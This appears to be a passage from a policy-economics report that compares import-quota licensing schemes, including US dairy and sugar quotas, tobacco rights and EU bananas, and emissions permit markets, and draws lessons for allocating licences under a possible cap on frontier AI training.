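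These are mostly duties to consider something. The agreement sets no percentage for newcomers and no minimum licence size. Kazakhstan reserves 10 per cent of its poultry quota for new suppliers, but another government could reserve much less and still say that it had considered newcomers.

The procedural duties are firmer. Governments must publish the rules before they take effect, 21 days ahead if practicable. They must also publish the size of the quota and its opening and closing dates. Every firm that meets the legal requirements must be equally eligible to apply. Rejected applicants can ask for the reasons and have a right of appeal. Officials normally have 30 days to decide on applications they consider as they arrive, and 60 days on applications they consider all together.

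None of this would bind a government that rationed AI training at home, since the agreement covers only imports. Even if it did apply, governments would very likely claim its national security exception for advanced AI. Still, the agreement is a useful guide to what an applicant could reasonably expect, which is much more than the American model review has offered.

Under Article XIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments dividing a quota among supplying countries should aim for the shares that those countries "might be expected to obtain in the absence of such restrictions". Skully traces the difficulty of doing this back to the League of Nations, whose conferences had produced four views by 1930 of how to run a quota without discriminating. Some delegates thought it impossible. Others wanted equal shares for every country, shares in proportion to past trade,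 or first come, first served. Delegates largely agreed that first come, first served was unfair to distant countries.

The drafters of the GATT never chose between these principles, and Article XIII leaves room for several of them, including the race to the border. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, whom Skully quotes, called the article "a rather sickly child". The USDA Economic Research Service noted in 2001 that the Uruguay Round had not settled which methods comply.

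Skully takes two tests from Article XIII. They are whether importers can fill the quota when doing so is profitable, and whether the trade goes to the suppliers that would win it under an ordinary tariff, which are the cheapest. To see why the second test matters, suppose that some exporters can deliver sugar for 100 a tonne and others for 130. Without a quota, the cheap exporters supply everyone. If a quota raises the home price to 150, both groups can make money. If first come, first served happens to split 1,000 tonnes evenly between them, 500 tonnes cost 30 a tonne more than necessary, and these extra costs use up 15,000 of the 50,000 in quota rent. In an auction, the cheap exporters would win because they could pay up to 50 a tonne for a licence and the others only 20.

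Skully (2001), in *Economics of Tariff-Rate Quota Administration*, ranks auctions as the best way to allocate import quota licences and historical allocation as the most likely to discriminate. This ranking depends on enough firms bidding and on the highest bidder being the most efficient, which is less certain for AI developers than for sugar exporters.

The WTO members' 2013 Bali decision also lets exporting countries press a government whose quota stays badly underfilled. The members concluded their second review of it in November 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Committee reviews farm policies, concludes TRQ Triennial Review, addresses food security* (2025).

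### US dairy licences

The United States divides its low-tariff imports of cheese, butter and dried milk by three methods at once. Importers need a licence only for the low tariff, and can bring in more if they pay the higher one. The Foreign Agricultural Service's *Adjustment of Appendices* (2025), a notice from the agency that runs the system, gives the quantities for 2025:

| Type of licence | Million kg | Share | Who gets it |
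|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 42.2 | 27% | Firms that held the same licence the year before |
| Lottery | 67.6 | 43% | Qualified applicants, by random draw |
| Designated | 47.7 | 30% | Importers that the exporting country's government names |
| Total | 157.5 | 100% | |

The mix varies widely between products. Historical holders have about 57 per cent of the butter quota, while all of the dried skim milk quota goes into the lottery.

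The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires every applicant to have a business office in the United States and a recent record in dairy. A cheese importer, for example, must have imported at least 57,000 kilograms in three or more shipments over the 12 months to the end of August, or at least 19,000 kilograms in eight or more. A firm can also qualify by running an approved plant that handled 450,000 kilograms of cheese. Unlicensed imports count towards the minimum. A firm that has never held a licence can therefore enter the lottery, but it must first import enough cheese at the higher tariff or of a kind that needs no licence, or build up a processing business.

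Historical holders get the same amount as the year before, for the same product from the same country, so the original division continues until a holder drops out or breaks the rules. However, if a holder gives back more than half of its licence in at least three years out of five, its new licence is cut to its average imports over those five years. For example, a firm with a licence for 100,000 kilograms that imported 40,000, 30,000, 100,000, 45,000 and 85,000 would go down to 60,000.

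The Foreign Agricultural Service suspended this rule and, in 2015, extended the suspension for seven years. It added another year in 2022, so the cuts could not begin until the 2024 quota year.

Every licensee must import at least 85 per cent of its licensed amount. A firm that imports less loses its licence for that product and country the next year, unless a carrier, a supplier or an event beyond its control caused the shortfall. It can avoid the penalty if, by 1 October, it surrenders the amount it won't use. For example, a firm licensed for 100,000 kilograms that surrenders 40,000 has to import only 51,000, which is 85 per cent of the remaining 60,000. Officials then offer the surrendered amounts to other firms, mainly through another lottery.

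Applicants for the main lottery rank the products they want, and officials draw names at random. Each winner gets a licence of a minimum size, which for cheese is usually 9,500, 19,000 or 38,000 kilograms, depending on how much is available. With 300,000 kilograms available, the minimum is 9,500, which is enough for 31 winners. If 60 firms apply, 29 get nothing. This is one practical answer to the problem of economic quantities, since each winner gets enough to be worth importing, whereas splitting the total among all 60 firms would make each licence tiny. A winner can't draw a second licence for the same product until every applicant has one, and relatives or companies under common ownership can't both win.

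The exporting country's government chooses which importers receive designated licences and how much each may import, a right that some countries won in trade negotiations. The American authorities check that the chosen firms are eligible and then normally issue the licences.

No holder may sell a licence or let anyone else use it for profit. The yearly fee is meant to cover the cost of running the system. It was 350 dollars a licence for 2026 and will be 325 for 2027, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On a 9,500-kilogram licence that is less than four cents a kilogram, so if the licence carries a substantial rent, the holder keeps most of it.

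When a historical holder permanently gives up or loses a licence, the quantity moves to the lottery. In the notice for 2025 that amounted to 820,892 kilograms, about 2 per cent of the historical total, and more than half of it was Swiss-type cheese from Norway. At that pace, half of the historical holders' remaining quantity would take about 26 years to move to the lottery.

A firm can also acquire historical rights by buying the business that holds them. In March 2026 the Foreign Agricultural Service's *Dairy Tariff-Rate Quota Import Licensing Program* (2026) proposed to end this. The agency argued that historical licences exist for firms that imported dairy goods before the quota began, so a buyer has no claim to them. It wanted to open those quantities to other applicants. The proposal would also bring the surrender deadline forward to 1 September and put designated quantities into the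 lottery if the exporting country named nobody in time. The old deadline was still in force in mid-June, according to eCFR's *Surrender and reallocation*, the government's online text of the rule.

A training cap would also need a rule for what happens to a developer's licences when another company buys it. If the licences passed to the buyer, a rich company without a training record could join the frontier group by taking over a developer that had one, and an established developer could increase its share by buying a rival.

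## Does the first owner of a licence decide who ends up using it?

American dairy importers are not allowed to sell their import licences. If they were, the first owner would not have to be the firm that imports. Under certain conditions, economic theory predicts that licences end up with the same users whether the government grandfathers them, auctions them or draws lots. The allocation method then decides only who gets the quota rent. If those conditions held for AI training, the choice between grandfathering and auction would not affect which developers reached the frontier.

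The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that two parties in a dispute, such as one over pollution, will reach the same efficient settlement whichever of them holds the legal right, if bargaining costs nothing. In 1972 David Montgomery proved a similar result for markets in pollution permits. The economists Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property.

### Two firms and 1,000 licences

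Suppose a country lets in 1,000 tonnes of sugar a year and two confectioners, A and B, want it. A gains 80 from its first tonne and B gains 60. Each firm's gain from a further tonne falls by 10 for every 100 tonnes it uses. If a licence to import one tonne costs 20, A uses 600 tonnes, because its gain from the 600th tonne equals the price of the licence, and B uses 400 for the same reason. Together they want 1,000 licences, so 20 is the market price.

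Suppose the government gives all 1,000 licences to B. B could use the 401st itself and gain a little under 20, or sell it to A for 20, so it keeps 400 and sells the other 600. If A gets them all instead, it keeps 600 and sells 400 to B.

| First owner | A uses | B uses | A's profit | B's profit | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has all 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 38,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 500 each | 600 | 400 | 28,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
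| B has all 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 18,000 | 28,000 | 0 |
| Auction | 600 | 400 | 18,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The total is 46,000 in every row, and the sugar goes to the same factories. A short formula gives the reason. If a firm receives L licences, uses u of them and can buy or sell at a price p, then

profit = G(u) + p × (L − u)

where G(u) is its gain from using u tonnes. The firm does best by raising u until one more tonne adds exactly p to G. L has no effect on that choice. It only adds a fixed sum, p × L, to the firm's profit. A free licence still costs its holder something to use, because the holder gives up the money that a buyer would have paid for it.

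The argument assumes that firms can trade licences, that trading costs nothing, that buyers can raise the money and that nobody controls the price. It also assumes that using a licence today does not earn a firm more licences later. When one of these assumptions fails, the first owner can affect who ends up using the licence.

### When holders cannot sell

If B receives all 1,000 licences and may not sell them, it uses 600 tonnes, beyond which more sugar is worth nothing to it. The other 400 licences go unused, A gets no sugar, and the total gain drops from 46,000 to 18,000. If each firm receives 500 instead, the total is 45,000, only slightly less than with trade. A ban on resale therefore does little harm when the initial allocation is close to the one trading would produce. Grandfathered shares may start close to that allocation but move away from it as firms change. Skully compares first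 come, first served to an annual government lottery, where good and bad luck even out over time. Historical allocation is like a single draw that stays in force for many years.

In the earlier sugar example, exporters with costs of 130 a tonne got half the quota and wasted 15,000 of the rent. The USDA Economic Research Service uses a more extreme version, in which the high-cost exporters need the full home price of 150 to break even. If they get half the licences, 25,000 of the 50,000 in quota rent is lost. No one receives that money as profit, because it pays for land and labour that produce sugar at a cost above the world price.

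Resale would prevent the loss in both cases. An exporter with costs of 130 earns 20 a tonne by using its licence, so it would rather sell the licence for 35. An exporter with costs of 100 would pay that and still make 15. Skully's ranking of auctions above historical allocation therefore applies only where governments forbid resale. The USDA Economic Research Service concludes that efficiency and the division of the rent are "separable". A government can give licences to whichever firms it wants to compensate, then let those firms sell the licences to whoever will make the best use of them.

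GATT Article XIII doesn't require governments to give export rights to the cheapest suppliers or to make the rights tradable, as Boughner, de Gorter and Sheldon point out in *The Economics of Two-Tier Tariff-Rate Import Quotas in Agriculture*. Some governments have reasons to prefer a ban on selling the rights. Skully mentions Caribbean sugar producers, where a sale could put a large part of the workforce out of a job. A government that chose AI developers for their safety record would likewise not want them to sell a training licence to whoever offered most. It could allow sales only to developers that met the same safety standard, which would keep some of the benefit of trade.

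### When trading is costly or buyers lack money

Suppose the buyer pays a fee of 4 per licence on every trade. If B starts with all the licences, A stops buying at 580, because any further tonne would add less than 4 more to A's profit than to B's. If A starts with them all, B buys only 380 and A keeps 620. The first owner now affects who uses 40 of the 1,000 tonnes, so small trading costs have a small effect.

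Actual trading fees have been modest. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, report that brokers in the Los Angeles smog market at first charged 150 dollars a trade plus 3.5 per cent of its value. In a later survey, traders put the fees at 1 to 3 per cent. Yet in 2008 an American appeals court called small transaction costs "hardly likely" when it struck down a large federal trading programme.

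Brokers' fees would hardly matter for a training licence worth many millions of dollars, but the need for official approval probably would. Fowlie and Perloff cite work by Juan Pablo Montero, who showed that firms unsure whether regulators will approve a trade tend to base their use on the permits they already have. A government that limited AI training for safety reasons would almost certainly want to review each transfer, and a slow or unpredictable review could leave licences with their first owners.

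Lack of cash can be a more serious obstacle. Suppose B has all the licences and A, a young firm that no bank will lend to, has only 5,000 to spend. The price falls to 10 and A buys 500 licences. Another tonne would add 30 to its profit, but it has no cash left. A would also get 500 in an auction. If the government had given A the licences, A would have used 600. Free licences can help a promising firm that investors undervalue, but only if that firm receives them. Grandfathering gives them to established firms, which usually find it easiest to borrow.

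### When a few firms control the licences

In the table, A and B both take the price of 20 as given. Suppose instead that B owns all 1,000 licences and can set one price for A. B does best by charging 40, and A buys only 400. If A owns all the licences and sets the price, it charges about 33 and B buys 267. A uses 400 tonnes if B is the first owner and 733 if A is, so the first owner now makes a large difference to who uses the licences. Robert Hahn made this point about pollution permits in 1984.

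Skully sees little problem with having few traders, citing experiments in which a few participants brought a market close to perfect efficiency. But those participants only wanted a good price. AI developers sell competing products, so one might refuse to sell a licence even at a good price, so as to keep a rival out.

Suppose an established developer already has a licence for a frontier run, and one more licence is available. The developer would earn 100 as the only company at the frontier, but if a rival joined it, each would earn 40. The rival would pay up to 40 for the licence. The established developer would lose 60 by letting the rival in, so it would not sell the licence for 40 if the government gave it one, and it would outbid the rival at auction. If the government gave the rival the licence for free, the established developer could offer 50 for it and both would be better off.

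The established developer ends up with the licence each time, as the independence property predicts, but customers are left with one supplier. These numbers assume that competition lowers the two companies' combined profit, which need not be true if the rival's model serves different customers. Where it is true, a ban on resale would protect competition, even though it wasted money in the sugar example. A limit on the share of licences one company may hold would do the same, and would still let other companies trade.

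### When using a licence earns another one

Updating lowers the real cost of using a licence. Suppose one more unit used today earns the firm s licences next year, and the price of a licence is p in both years. The extra unit costs the firm p now and brings back s × p later, or slightly less after interest. Its real cost is

p × (1 − s)

If p is 20 and s is one half, the firm gets back 10 of the 20 it pays, so updating works as a subsidy to current use.

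Under a fixed cap, firms cannot all respond by using more. If A and B both receive this subsidy, they bid the licence price up to 40, so the real cost is 20 again and they still use 600 and 400 tonnes. The division changes only if some firms receive the subsidy and others do not. If officials count the use of B, an established importer, but not of A, a newcomer, the price settles at about 27. A's use falls from 600 tonnes to 533, and B's rises from 400 to 467.

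Updating can also encourage use outside the cap. Under a tariff-rate quota, an importer might lose 8 a tonne by paying the higher tariff. If each tonne also earns half a licence, and a full licence is worth 20, the importer gains 2 a tonne and brings in sugar it would otherwise have left abroad. AI developers would likewise have a reason to do training they had no other use for, if it counted towards their record. This incentive would be strongest just before a cap began, if companies expected that year to become the base period. A government could avoid such a rush by choosing a base period that was already over when it announced the cap.

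### What happened in emissions markets

Emissions markets offer the best evidence on the independence property, because governments have allowed trade and handed out permits in different ways. The property is still hard to test because regulators usually give more permits to plants that pollute more, so permits and pollution will be correlated even if the permits have no effect on pollution.

Fowlie and Perloff avoided this problem by studying RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxide permits in the Los Angeles area. It opened in 1994 with 392 facilities, which received free permits based on their past fuel use and the regulator's view of how far they could cut emissions. Regulators reduced the number of permits every year. To avoid a rush of trading at the end of each year, they randomly assigned facilities to two groups, cutting one group's permits every January and the other's every July. Between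 January and June, being in the July group gave a facility about 13 per cent more permits.

In a plain comparison, facilities with 10 per cent more permits emitted 4 to 5 per cent more. Fowlie and Perloff then looked only at the differences in permits created by the random grouping. Their estimates of the effect on emissions were slightly to moderately negative, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The link in the plain comparison arose mostly because heavy polluters received more permits.

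J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the version published in 2013, cautions that the margins of error were too wide to rule out an important effect. The random grouping also changed only the timing of the permits. A facility could use a permit at any point in its 12 months, so it could have evened out the difference without trading. Fowlie and Perloff repeated the test with yearly figures, but the result was too imprecise to settle the matter. They also note that they could not test whether free permits affected long-term decisions. Those decisions matter most for AI, because a developer needs chips, staff and data long before it trains a frontier model.

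The European carbon market provides a test over a longer period. In 2013 power companies in most EU countries lost a large share of their free allowances and had to buy replacements, while companies in eight countries kept a significant number. *Coase and Cap-and-Trade* (Zaklan, 2023) compares the two groups before and after the change, using data from 2009 to 2017 on 385 firms, 304 of them in the group that lost free allowances.

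Zaklan matched each firm that lost free allowances with a similar one that kept them. Emissions fell by about 5 to 8 per cent more among the firms that lost them, which is within the margin of error. A comparison without matching showed a larger fall, but the two groups were already diverging before 2013. The larger firms bought allowances to replace the free ones. The smallest quarter of firms seem to have cut their emissions by 14 to 19 per cent instead, perhaps because trading costs were a greater burden for them. These small firms produced less than 1 per cent of the sector's emissions.

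Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024), in *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, repeated the analysis with other methods. Their results agreed with the original for the sector as a whole and for large firms, but they mostly did not find the effect on small firms. When they changed the definition of which firms had lost their free allowances, most of the estimates switched sign. The evidence for independence among large power companies is therefore decent but not conclusive.

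### Windfall profits

European electricity prices provide a different kind of evidence. From 2005 to 2007, power companies received most of the allowances they needed for free. According to the formula, a free allowance should raise the price of electricity as much as a bought one, because the company could have sold it. If using a free allowance costs its holder nothing, it should not have raised the price.

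Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, give an example in which allowances cost 20 euros a tonne. A typical coal plant emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so it uses allowances worth 17 euros. If coal plants set the market price, the price of electricity rises by 17 euros per megawatt-hour. A coal plant that received its allowances for free keeps the 17 euros. A gas plant emits only 0.48 tonnes and uses allowances worth 9.60 euros, so it gains 7.40 euros even if it has to buy them all.

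Sijm and colleagues estimated from German and Dutch electricity prices that companies passed on between 60 and 100 per cent of the value of the allowances. They assumed that only fuel and carbon costs moved electricity prices, which is a strong assumption because German prices kept climbing in late 2005 after carbon and coal costs had levelled off. They also list reasons why a company might pass on less than the full amount. One is updating, which gives a company a reason to keep its price down and sell more if it expects today's output to earn it allowances later.

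The windfall profits suggest that the companies did treat free allowances as a cost, in line with the theory. AI developers with free training licences would probably do the same and charge whatever customers would pay for a scarce product. Models would therefore probably be no cheaper under grandfathering than under an auction.

These tests come from markets with hundreds of firms, standard permits and easy trade, where firms mostly had no reason to withhold permits from each other. Frontier AI has a handful of developers that compete directly, so the results are weak evidence that trade would correct a bad first allocation of training licences.

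### Competing for free licences

Even where the first owner of a licence doesn't affect who ends up using it, firms can spend a lot competing to be that owner. In 1974 the economist Anne Krueger argued that firms spend real resources trying to win import licences, and called this rent-seeking. They hire lobbyists, open offices near the ministry and employ people to fill in applications. In one of Krueger's examples, a government hands out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, which gives firms a reason to build factories they don't need.

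Suppose ten firms have an equal chance of winning all the licences, which are worth 50,000 in total. Each chance is worth 5,000, so each firm would be willing to spend up to that amount. If they all do, they spend 50,000 and use up the whole rent. This is an upper limit, since a firm that expects a favoured rival to win will spend much less. Skully explains that the rent attracts wasteful efforts to claim it because nobody has a clear title to it.

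A race to the border wastes resources in much the same way. Before the Second World War, the United States had a tariff quota for Canadian cattle that reopened every quarter. Skully quotes a 1950 account of how farmers rushed their animals to St Paul, Minnesota, to pay a tariff of 1.5 cents a pound instead of 3. The sudden arrivals depressed the local price, and farmers in both countries lost money.

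The money paid in an auction goes to the treasury, which can spend it on something else, whereas nobody gets back the hours that lobbyists and lawyers have worked. Auctions also involve some waste, particularly if each winner pays exactly what it bid, because bidders then have a reason to spend money finding out what their competitors will offer.

Grandfathering can limit rent-seeking if the government fixes an old base period and never reopens it. Firms will still fight over which period to use. A developer that did its largest training run in 2025 would argue for that year, while one that caught up in 2026 would want the later one. They could also argue about whether to count post-training or failed runs. A government could reduce these disputes by fixing the base period and the counting rules before many companies knew how the rules would affect them.

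### A seller who takes the rent

A powerful supplier might take the rent that would otherwise go to the licence holder or the treasury. Krishna (1990), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, showed that a licence auction may raise no revenue when a monopolist supplies the imported good.

Suppose a foreign company is the only maker of a machine that costs it 20 to produce. It sells 40 machines a year in the importing country at 60 each. The government then limits imports to 30 and auctions the licences. Buyers would now pay 70 for a machine, so if the maker kept its price at 60, each licence would be worth 10 and the auction would raise 300. But the maker can charge 70 and still sell all 30 machines. Importers then make no profit on a machine, so they bid nothing for a licence, and the 300 goes to the maker instead of the government.

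Krishna found that the auction never raises revenue if the maker can charge each country a separate price. If the maker has to charge roughly the same price everywhere, because traders would otherwise buy in the cheap country and sell in the expensive one, the licences have value only when the quota is well below what the country would have imported anyway. Krishna concluded that forecasts of auction revenue are too high when they assume competition. Krishna had earlier found that, in a market with a few foreign sellers, auctions also raise nothing unless the quota is quite strict.

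In *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, Krishna suggested giving the seller part of the auction revenue, so that it would have less reason to raise its price until the licences are worth nothing.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a dominant chip maker. If a government capped training, the chip maker might try to raise its price until the training licences were worthless. Unlike Krishna's monopolist, it would then drive away customers who wanted the same chips to run finished models, a use the cap would not limit.

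Suppose a chip-hour costs the maker 1 dollar and sells for 2, and customers who run models will not pay more. Developers use a billion chip-hours a year. The cap allows 100 million of them for training, and each licensed training hour is worth 10 dollars to the developer that uses it. At a price of 2 dollars, the chip maker's profit is a billion dollars a year, and a licence is worth 8 dollars per training hour. At 10 dollars, the chip maker would sell only the training hours and its profit would fall to 900 million, so it would keep the price at 2. If the cap allowed 200 million training hours, charging 10 dollars would raise its profit to 1.8 billion, so it would raise the price and the licences would be worth nothing.

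The answer therefore depends on how much of the demand for chips comes from training and how valuable the licensed training is. Real customers would drop out gradually as the price rose, so a chip maker would probably choose a price in between and take part of the rent. This would be easier under a mild cap, where a slight price rise could absorb the small rent. That matches Krishna's finding about quotas close to the normal level of imports.

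Other things would limit the chip maker's ability to raise prices. It cannot raise the price of chips that developers already own, which would do much of the licensed training in the first years. A cap would also free some chips from training, and their owners could rent them out or use them to run models, which would push prices down. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, so it would not pay the higher price.

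Cloud providers could be in a stronger position, because they can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A provider with few competitors could charge more for licensed training and leave its other prices alone. Training would then be a separate market, as in Krishna's model of a monopolist that sets a different price in each country, and the provider could take nearly all the licence rent. A government that expected large sums from auctioning training licences would need to know how many bidders owned their chips and how many would have to rent them.

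## What happened where licences followed past imports?

In theory, grandfathering wastes little if holders can trade their licences and cannot earn more by using more today. Governments have rarely met both conditions. American sugar quotas are still based on trade in the 1970s, and the countries that hold them cannot sell them. The European Union let banana importers trade licences, but allocated the licences according to recent trade, which importers could influence. The United States did much the same with oil, and India gave manufacturers licences for foreign materials in proportion to the size of their factories.

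### American sugar

The United States lets in at least 1,117,195 tonnes of raw cane sugar a year at a low tariff and divides this amount among 40 countries. Each country's share depends on how much of America's imported sugar it supplied between 1975 and 1981, when exporters had fairly free access to the American market. The present quota began in 1982.

The sugar market was unusual in those years, however. Skully, in *U.S. TRQs for Peanuts, Sugar, and Tobacco*, notes that the world price passed 30 cents a pound in some months. Almost any producer could make money at that price, so some high-cost countries built up a trade record. Earlier shares had been just as hard to change. The 1934 quota set shares according to trade from 1931 to 1933, and Congress made only small adjustments until the embargo on Cuba forced it to give Cuba's share to others.

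American refiners may also import raw sugar outside the quota if they refine it and export it again within 90 days. No country shares apply to this trade, so refiners can buy wherever sugar is cheapest to grow and ship. Their choices in the mid-1990s looked quite different from the quota:

| Supplier | Share of re-export trade | Share of the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Colombia | 20.2% | 2.3% |
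| Costa Rica | 11.4% | 1.4% |
| Honduras | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Dominican Republic | 9.2% | 17.0% |
| El Salvador | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Nicaragua | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| All others | 1.6% | 69.2% |

Even so, quota holders shipped nearly all the sugar they were allowed to. *Sugar Program* (1999), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, found that imports fell only about 3 per cent short of the quota from 1996 to 1998. Raw sugar sold for 22.2 cents a pound in the United States and 11.6 cents on the world market, so a producer whose costs were almost twice the world price could still make a profit.

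Taiwan always filled its share of the US sugar quota in the 1990s, although it grew less sugar than it consumed. It sent about 24,000 short tons a year to the United States and imported the same amount to replace it, usually from Australia or Thailand. The Philippines was also short of sugar, and offered its mills 1.2 tons of imported sugar for every ton they delivered for export to America. Skully notes that sending Australian or Guatemalan sugar straight to the United States would have been cheaper for Taiwan, but the rules required each country to ship its own.

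A high fill rate therefore shows that licences are worth using, but not that the cheapest suppliers hold them. Similarly, an AI developer with poor algorithms would probably use every operation that a free training licence allowed, so a government could learn little from full use of a training cap about whether it had chosen the right developers.

The sugar quota's fill rate later got worse. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023) found that imports fell short of the quota by an average of 13 per cent from 2006 to 2022. The shortfall came to about 2.8 million tonnes, worth 1.67 billion dollars at American prices. Half of the 40 countries filled less than 75 per cent of their shares. Seven had shipped nothing for 15 years, including Haiti and Gabon, which have never used their shares, and Mexico, which sells its sugar under a separate agreement. Taiwan's rate had fallen to 62 per cent, while Guatemala,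 El Salvador and South Africa reached 98 per cent.

GAO blames the old base period for part of the shortfall. A smaller gap between American and world sugar prices may explain some of the rest, since it would have given high-cost exporters less reason to ship. The gap averaged 11.7 cents a pound from 2003 to 2007 and 8.4 cents from 2008 to 2014, when Mexico could sell freely in the United States. But the shortfalls continued after the gap widened to 13.2 cents. In 2021 and 2022 some buyers paid the full tariff on sugar from outside the quota while part of the quota went unfilled, so weak demand cannot be the main reason in those years.

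Late decisions made things worse. Officials can pass unused shares to other countries, and did so in 11 of the years from 2010 to 2022. In five of those years they announced it in June or later, with less than four months of the quota year left. Some exporting countries told GAO that by then they had already shipped their normal amount and could hardly arrange another cargo. Extra quota also came late in 2021, when the government shared out a further 90,100 tonnes in late August, including 867 tonnes for India, and allowed deliveries until 31 October, a month longer than usual (Federal Register, *Fiscal Year 2021 Allocation of Additional Tariff-Rate Quota Volume*, 2021).

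The sugar industry objected to the 2023 study for other reasons. The American Sugar Alliance's *Farm Policy Experts Respond to Inaccuracies in GAO Sugar Report* complains that it relied on old analyses and overlooked foreign subsidies and the benefits of a domestic supply. The alliance's head of economics also called the study flawed in a letter, *Don't offshore our American family farms* (Johansson, 2024). The alliance's reply does not discuss the country shares. American growers have little reason to complain about them, since unfilled quotas help to keep prices up.

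GAO had already asked trade officials in 1999 to consider changing the method. They doubted that a change would be practical and warned of commercial uncertainty. By July 2003 they had changed nothing, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. When GAO asked again in 2023, the officials agreed to study alternatives and named three that trade law might allow: first come, first served, a division that all present holders accept, or a new base period. Present holders are unlikely to agree, because a larger share for one country means a smaller share for another. Skully knew of no case in which a government had redistributed shares in the way the trade rules envisage. As of spring 2026 the Department of Agriculture was still finalising its study, and GAO listed all three of its 2023 recommendations as open.

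USTR (2023) moved faster in November 2023, reallocating 223,740 tonnes, a fifth of the quota, less than two months into the quota year. But a reallocation before March adds no sugar overall, because the United States lowers Mexico's export limit to match. In August 2025 USDA's *U.S. Sugar Monthly Import and Re-Exports* (2025) put that year's shortfall at 203,000 tonnes, about 18 per cent of the quota, although new American tariffs may also have discouraged exporters. USTR (2025) again based the following year's shares on historical trade.

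For the year from October 2026, the government did change the shares, but it took sugar from Brazil, a reliable supplier that had filled 96 per cent of its share from 2006 to 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Sugar TRQs Allocated for FY 2027* lists Brazil at 100,000 tonnes, and USTR held back another 55,993 tonnes for later. According to the Dominican presidency's statement *República Dominicana amplía su acceso al mercado azucarero de Estados Unidos* (2026), Washington had taken that amount from Brazil's share and spread it over 28 countries. The Dominican Republic got the most, 11,931 tonnes, which its foreign minister called a sign of the trust the country had built as a trading partner. The Republic of Congo kept its 7,258 tonnes, although it had shipped nothing from 2006 to 2022.

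The shares could soon be worth more. The United States has proposed a duty of 44 to 60 cents a kilogram on sugar beyond the quota, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026), and is taking comments until 30 December. The present duty on raw sugar beyond the quota is about 34 cents, and sugar within the quota pays about 1.5 cents. The rent cannot exceed the gap between the two duties, so its ceiling would rise from about 32 cents a kilogram to between 43 and 59.

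### Tobacco and peanuts

Shares of the American sugar quota belong to countries, not firms, so Skully turns to tobacco farming in North Carolina for evidence on private holders. A 1934 law let each farm grow a set amount of tobacco without paying a penalty tax, and that amount was based on the farm's sales from 1930 to 1932. From the 1960s, owners could lease these rights to other farmers, but only within the same county.

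By 1977 the yearly rent for the right to grow a pound of tobacco ranged from 6 cents in one county to 60 in another. Growing towns had made land and labour expensive in some places, while machines had cut costs in the flat counties of the east. Rucker, Thurman and Sumner, whose 1995 study Skully draws on, estimated that if farmers could have leased rights across county lines, the rent would have settled at 44.2 cents everywhere and tobacco growing would have moved east. Owners of the rights would have gained 30.7 million dollars and growers lost 18.5 million, a net gain of 12.2 million, or about 3.8 per cent.

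These figures come from a simulation, but it started from rents that farmers had paid. They suggest that shares more than 40 years old wasted fairly little, at least where holders could trade with their neighbours. The restriction survived because it divided people who might otherwise have campaigned together. Free leasing would have benefited growers and hurt owners in the east, but hurt growers and benefited owners in the rest of the state. Any politician who supported the change would therefore have upset some local voters.

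The quota on imported tobacco shows how easily an allocation can be blamed for the effects of weak demand. In 1995 the United States divided 150,700 tonnes among its suppliers and gave more than half to Brazil. Importers used 77 per cent of the quota in 1996–97 but only 49 per cent two years later. Skully attributes the fall mainly to weak demand, because American factories made 755 billion cigarettes in 1996 and only about 625 billion in 1999. The fixed shares also did some harm. The Philippines never used more than 10 per cent of its 3,000 tonnes, while another 3,000 tonnes, open to suppliers without a share, filled almost completely every year.

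The United States guaranteed Argentina 78 per cent of its peanut quota without specifying which firms could use that share. Any importer could bring in Argentine peanuts until the share was full, so Argentine exporters were not guaranteed the rent. Argentina complained to the WTO that the rent belonged to it or its firms.

### From countries to companies

The 13 per cent shortfall in sugar is a poor forecast for a training cap, because some of the trouble with sugar would not arise among companies. A country that stops exporting sugar keeps its place in the quota, whereas a bankrupt AI developer would lose its licences or sell them. American officials also have to consider how 39 other holders and the WTO would react to a new division. A government that licensed its own developers could set an expiry date from the start, or a use-it-or-lose-it rule like the one for American dairy importers.

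AI licence shares would probably also gradually stop matching holders' abilities, as shares did among tobacco farmers and sugar exporters. In both cases, the holders who stood to lose from a change helped keep the old shares in place. AI developers' relative abilities can change in a year or two, much faster than those of farming regions, so a base period could be out of date soon after the government set it.

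Under an international cap on AI training, countries would receive shares first, as they did with textile quotas. Importing countries gave those quotas to exporting countries, whose governments divided them among their own firms. Skully cites an estimate by Trela and Whalley that this division wasted eight times as much as the quotas themselves, mainly because the governments tended to allocate them according to past exports.

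### European bananas

Until 1993, EU countries had different rules for importing bananas. Germany let them in freely, while France and Britain protected their traditional suppliers. The EU then introduced one system for all members. It allowed in 2 million tonnes a year at a low tariff, mostly from Latin America, and raised this to about 2.55 million by 1995. A separate duty-free quota of 857,700 tonnes went to African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) countries, many of them former European colonies.

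According to *The Banana Dispute* (Herrmann, Kramb and Mönnich, 2000), firms that had sold Latin American bananas, mostly multinationals such as Chiquita and Dole, received 66.5 per cent of the licences for the larger quota. Firms that had sold EU or ACP bananas received 30 per cent, and newcomers 3.5 per cent. Established firms in both groups got credit according to the work they had done, with importing counting for 57 per cent, the next stage of trade for 15 and ripening for 28. A firm that had imported 100,000 tonnes a year and sold them on at the port could claim 57,000 tonnes, while a firm that had ripened the same bananas could claim 28,000.

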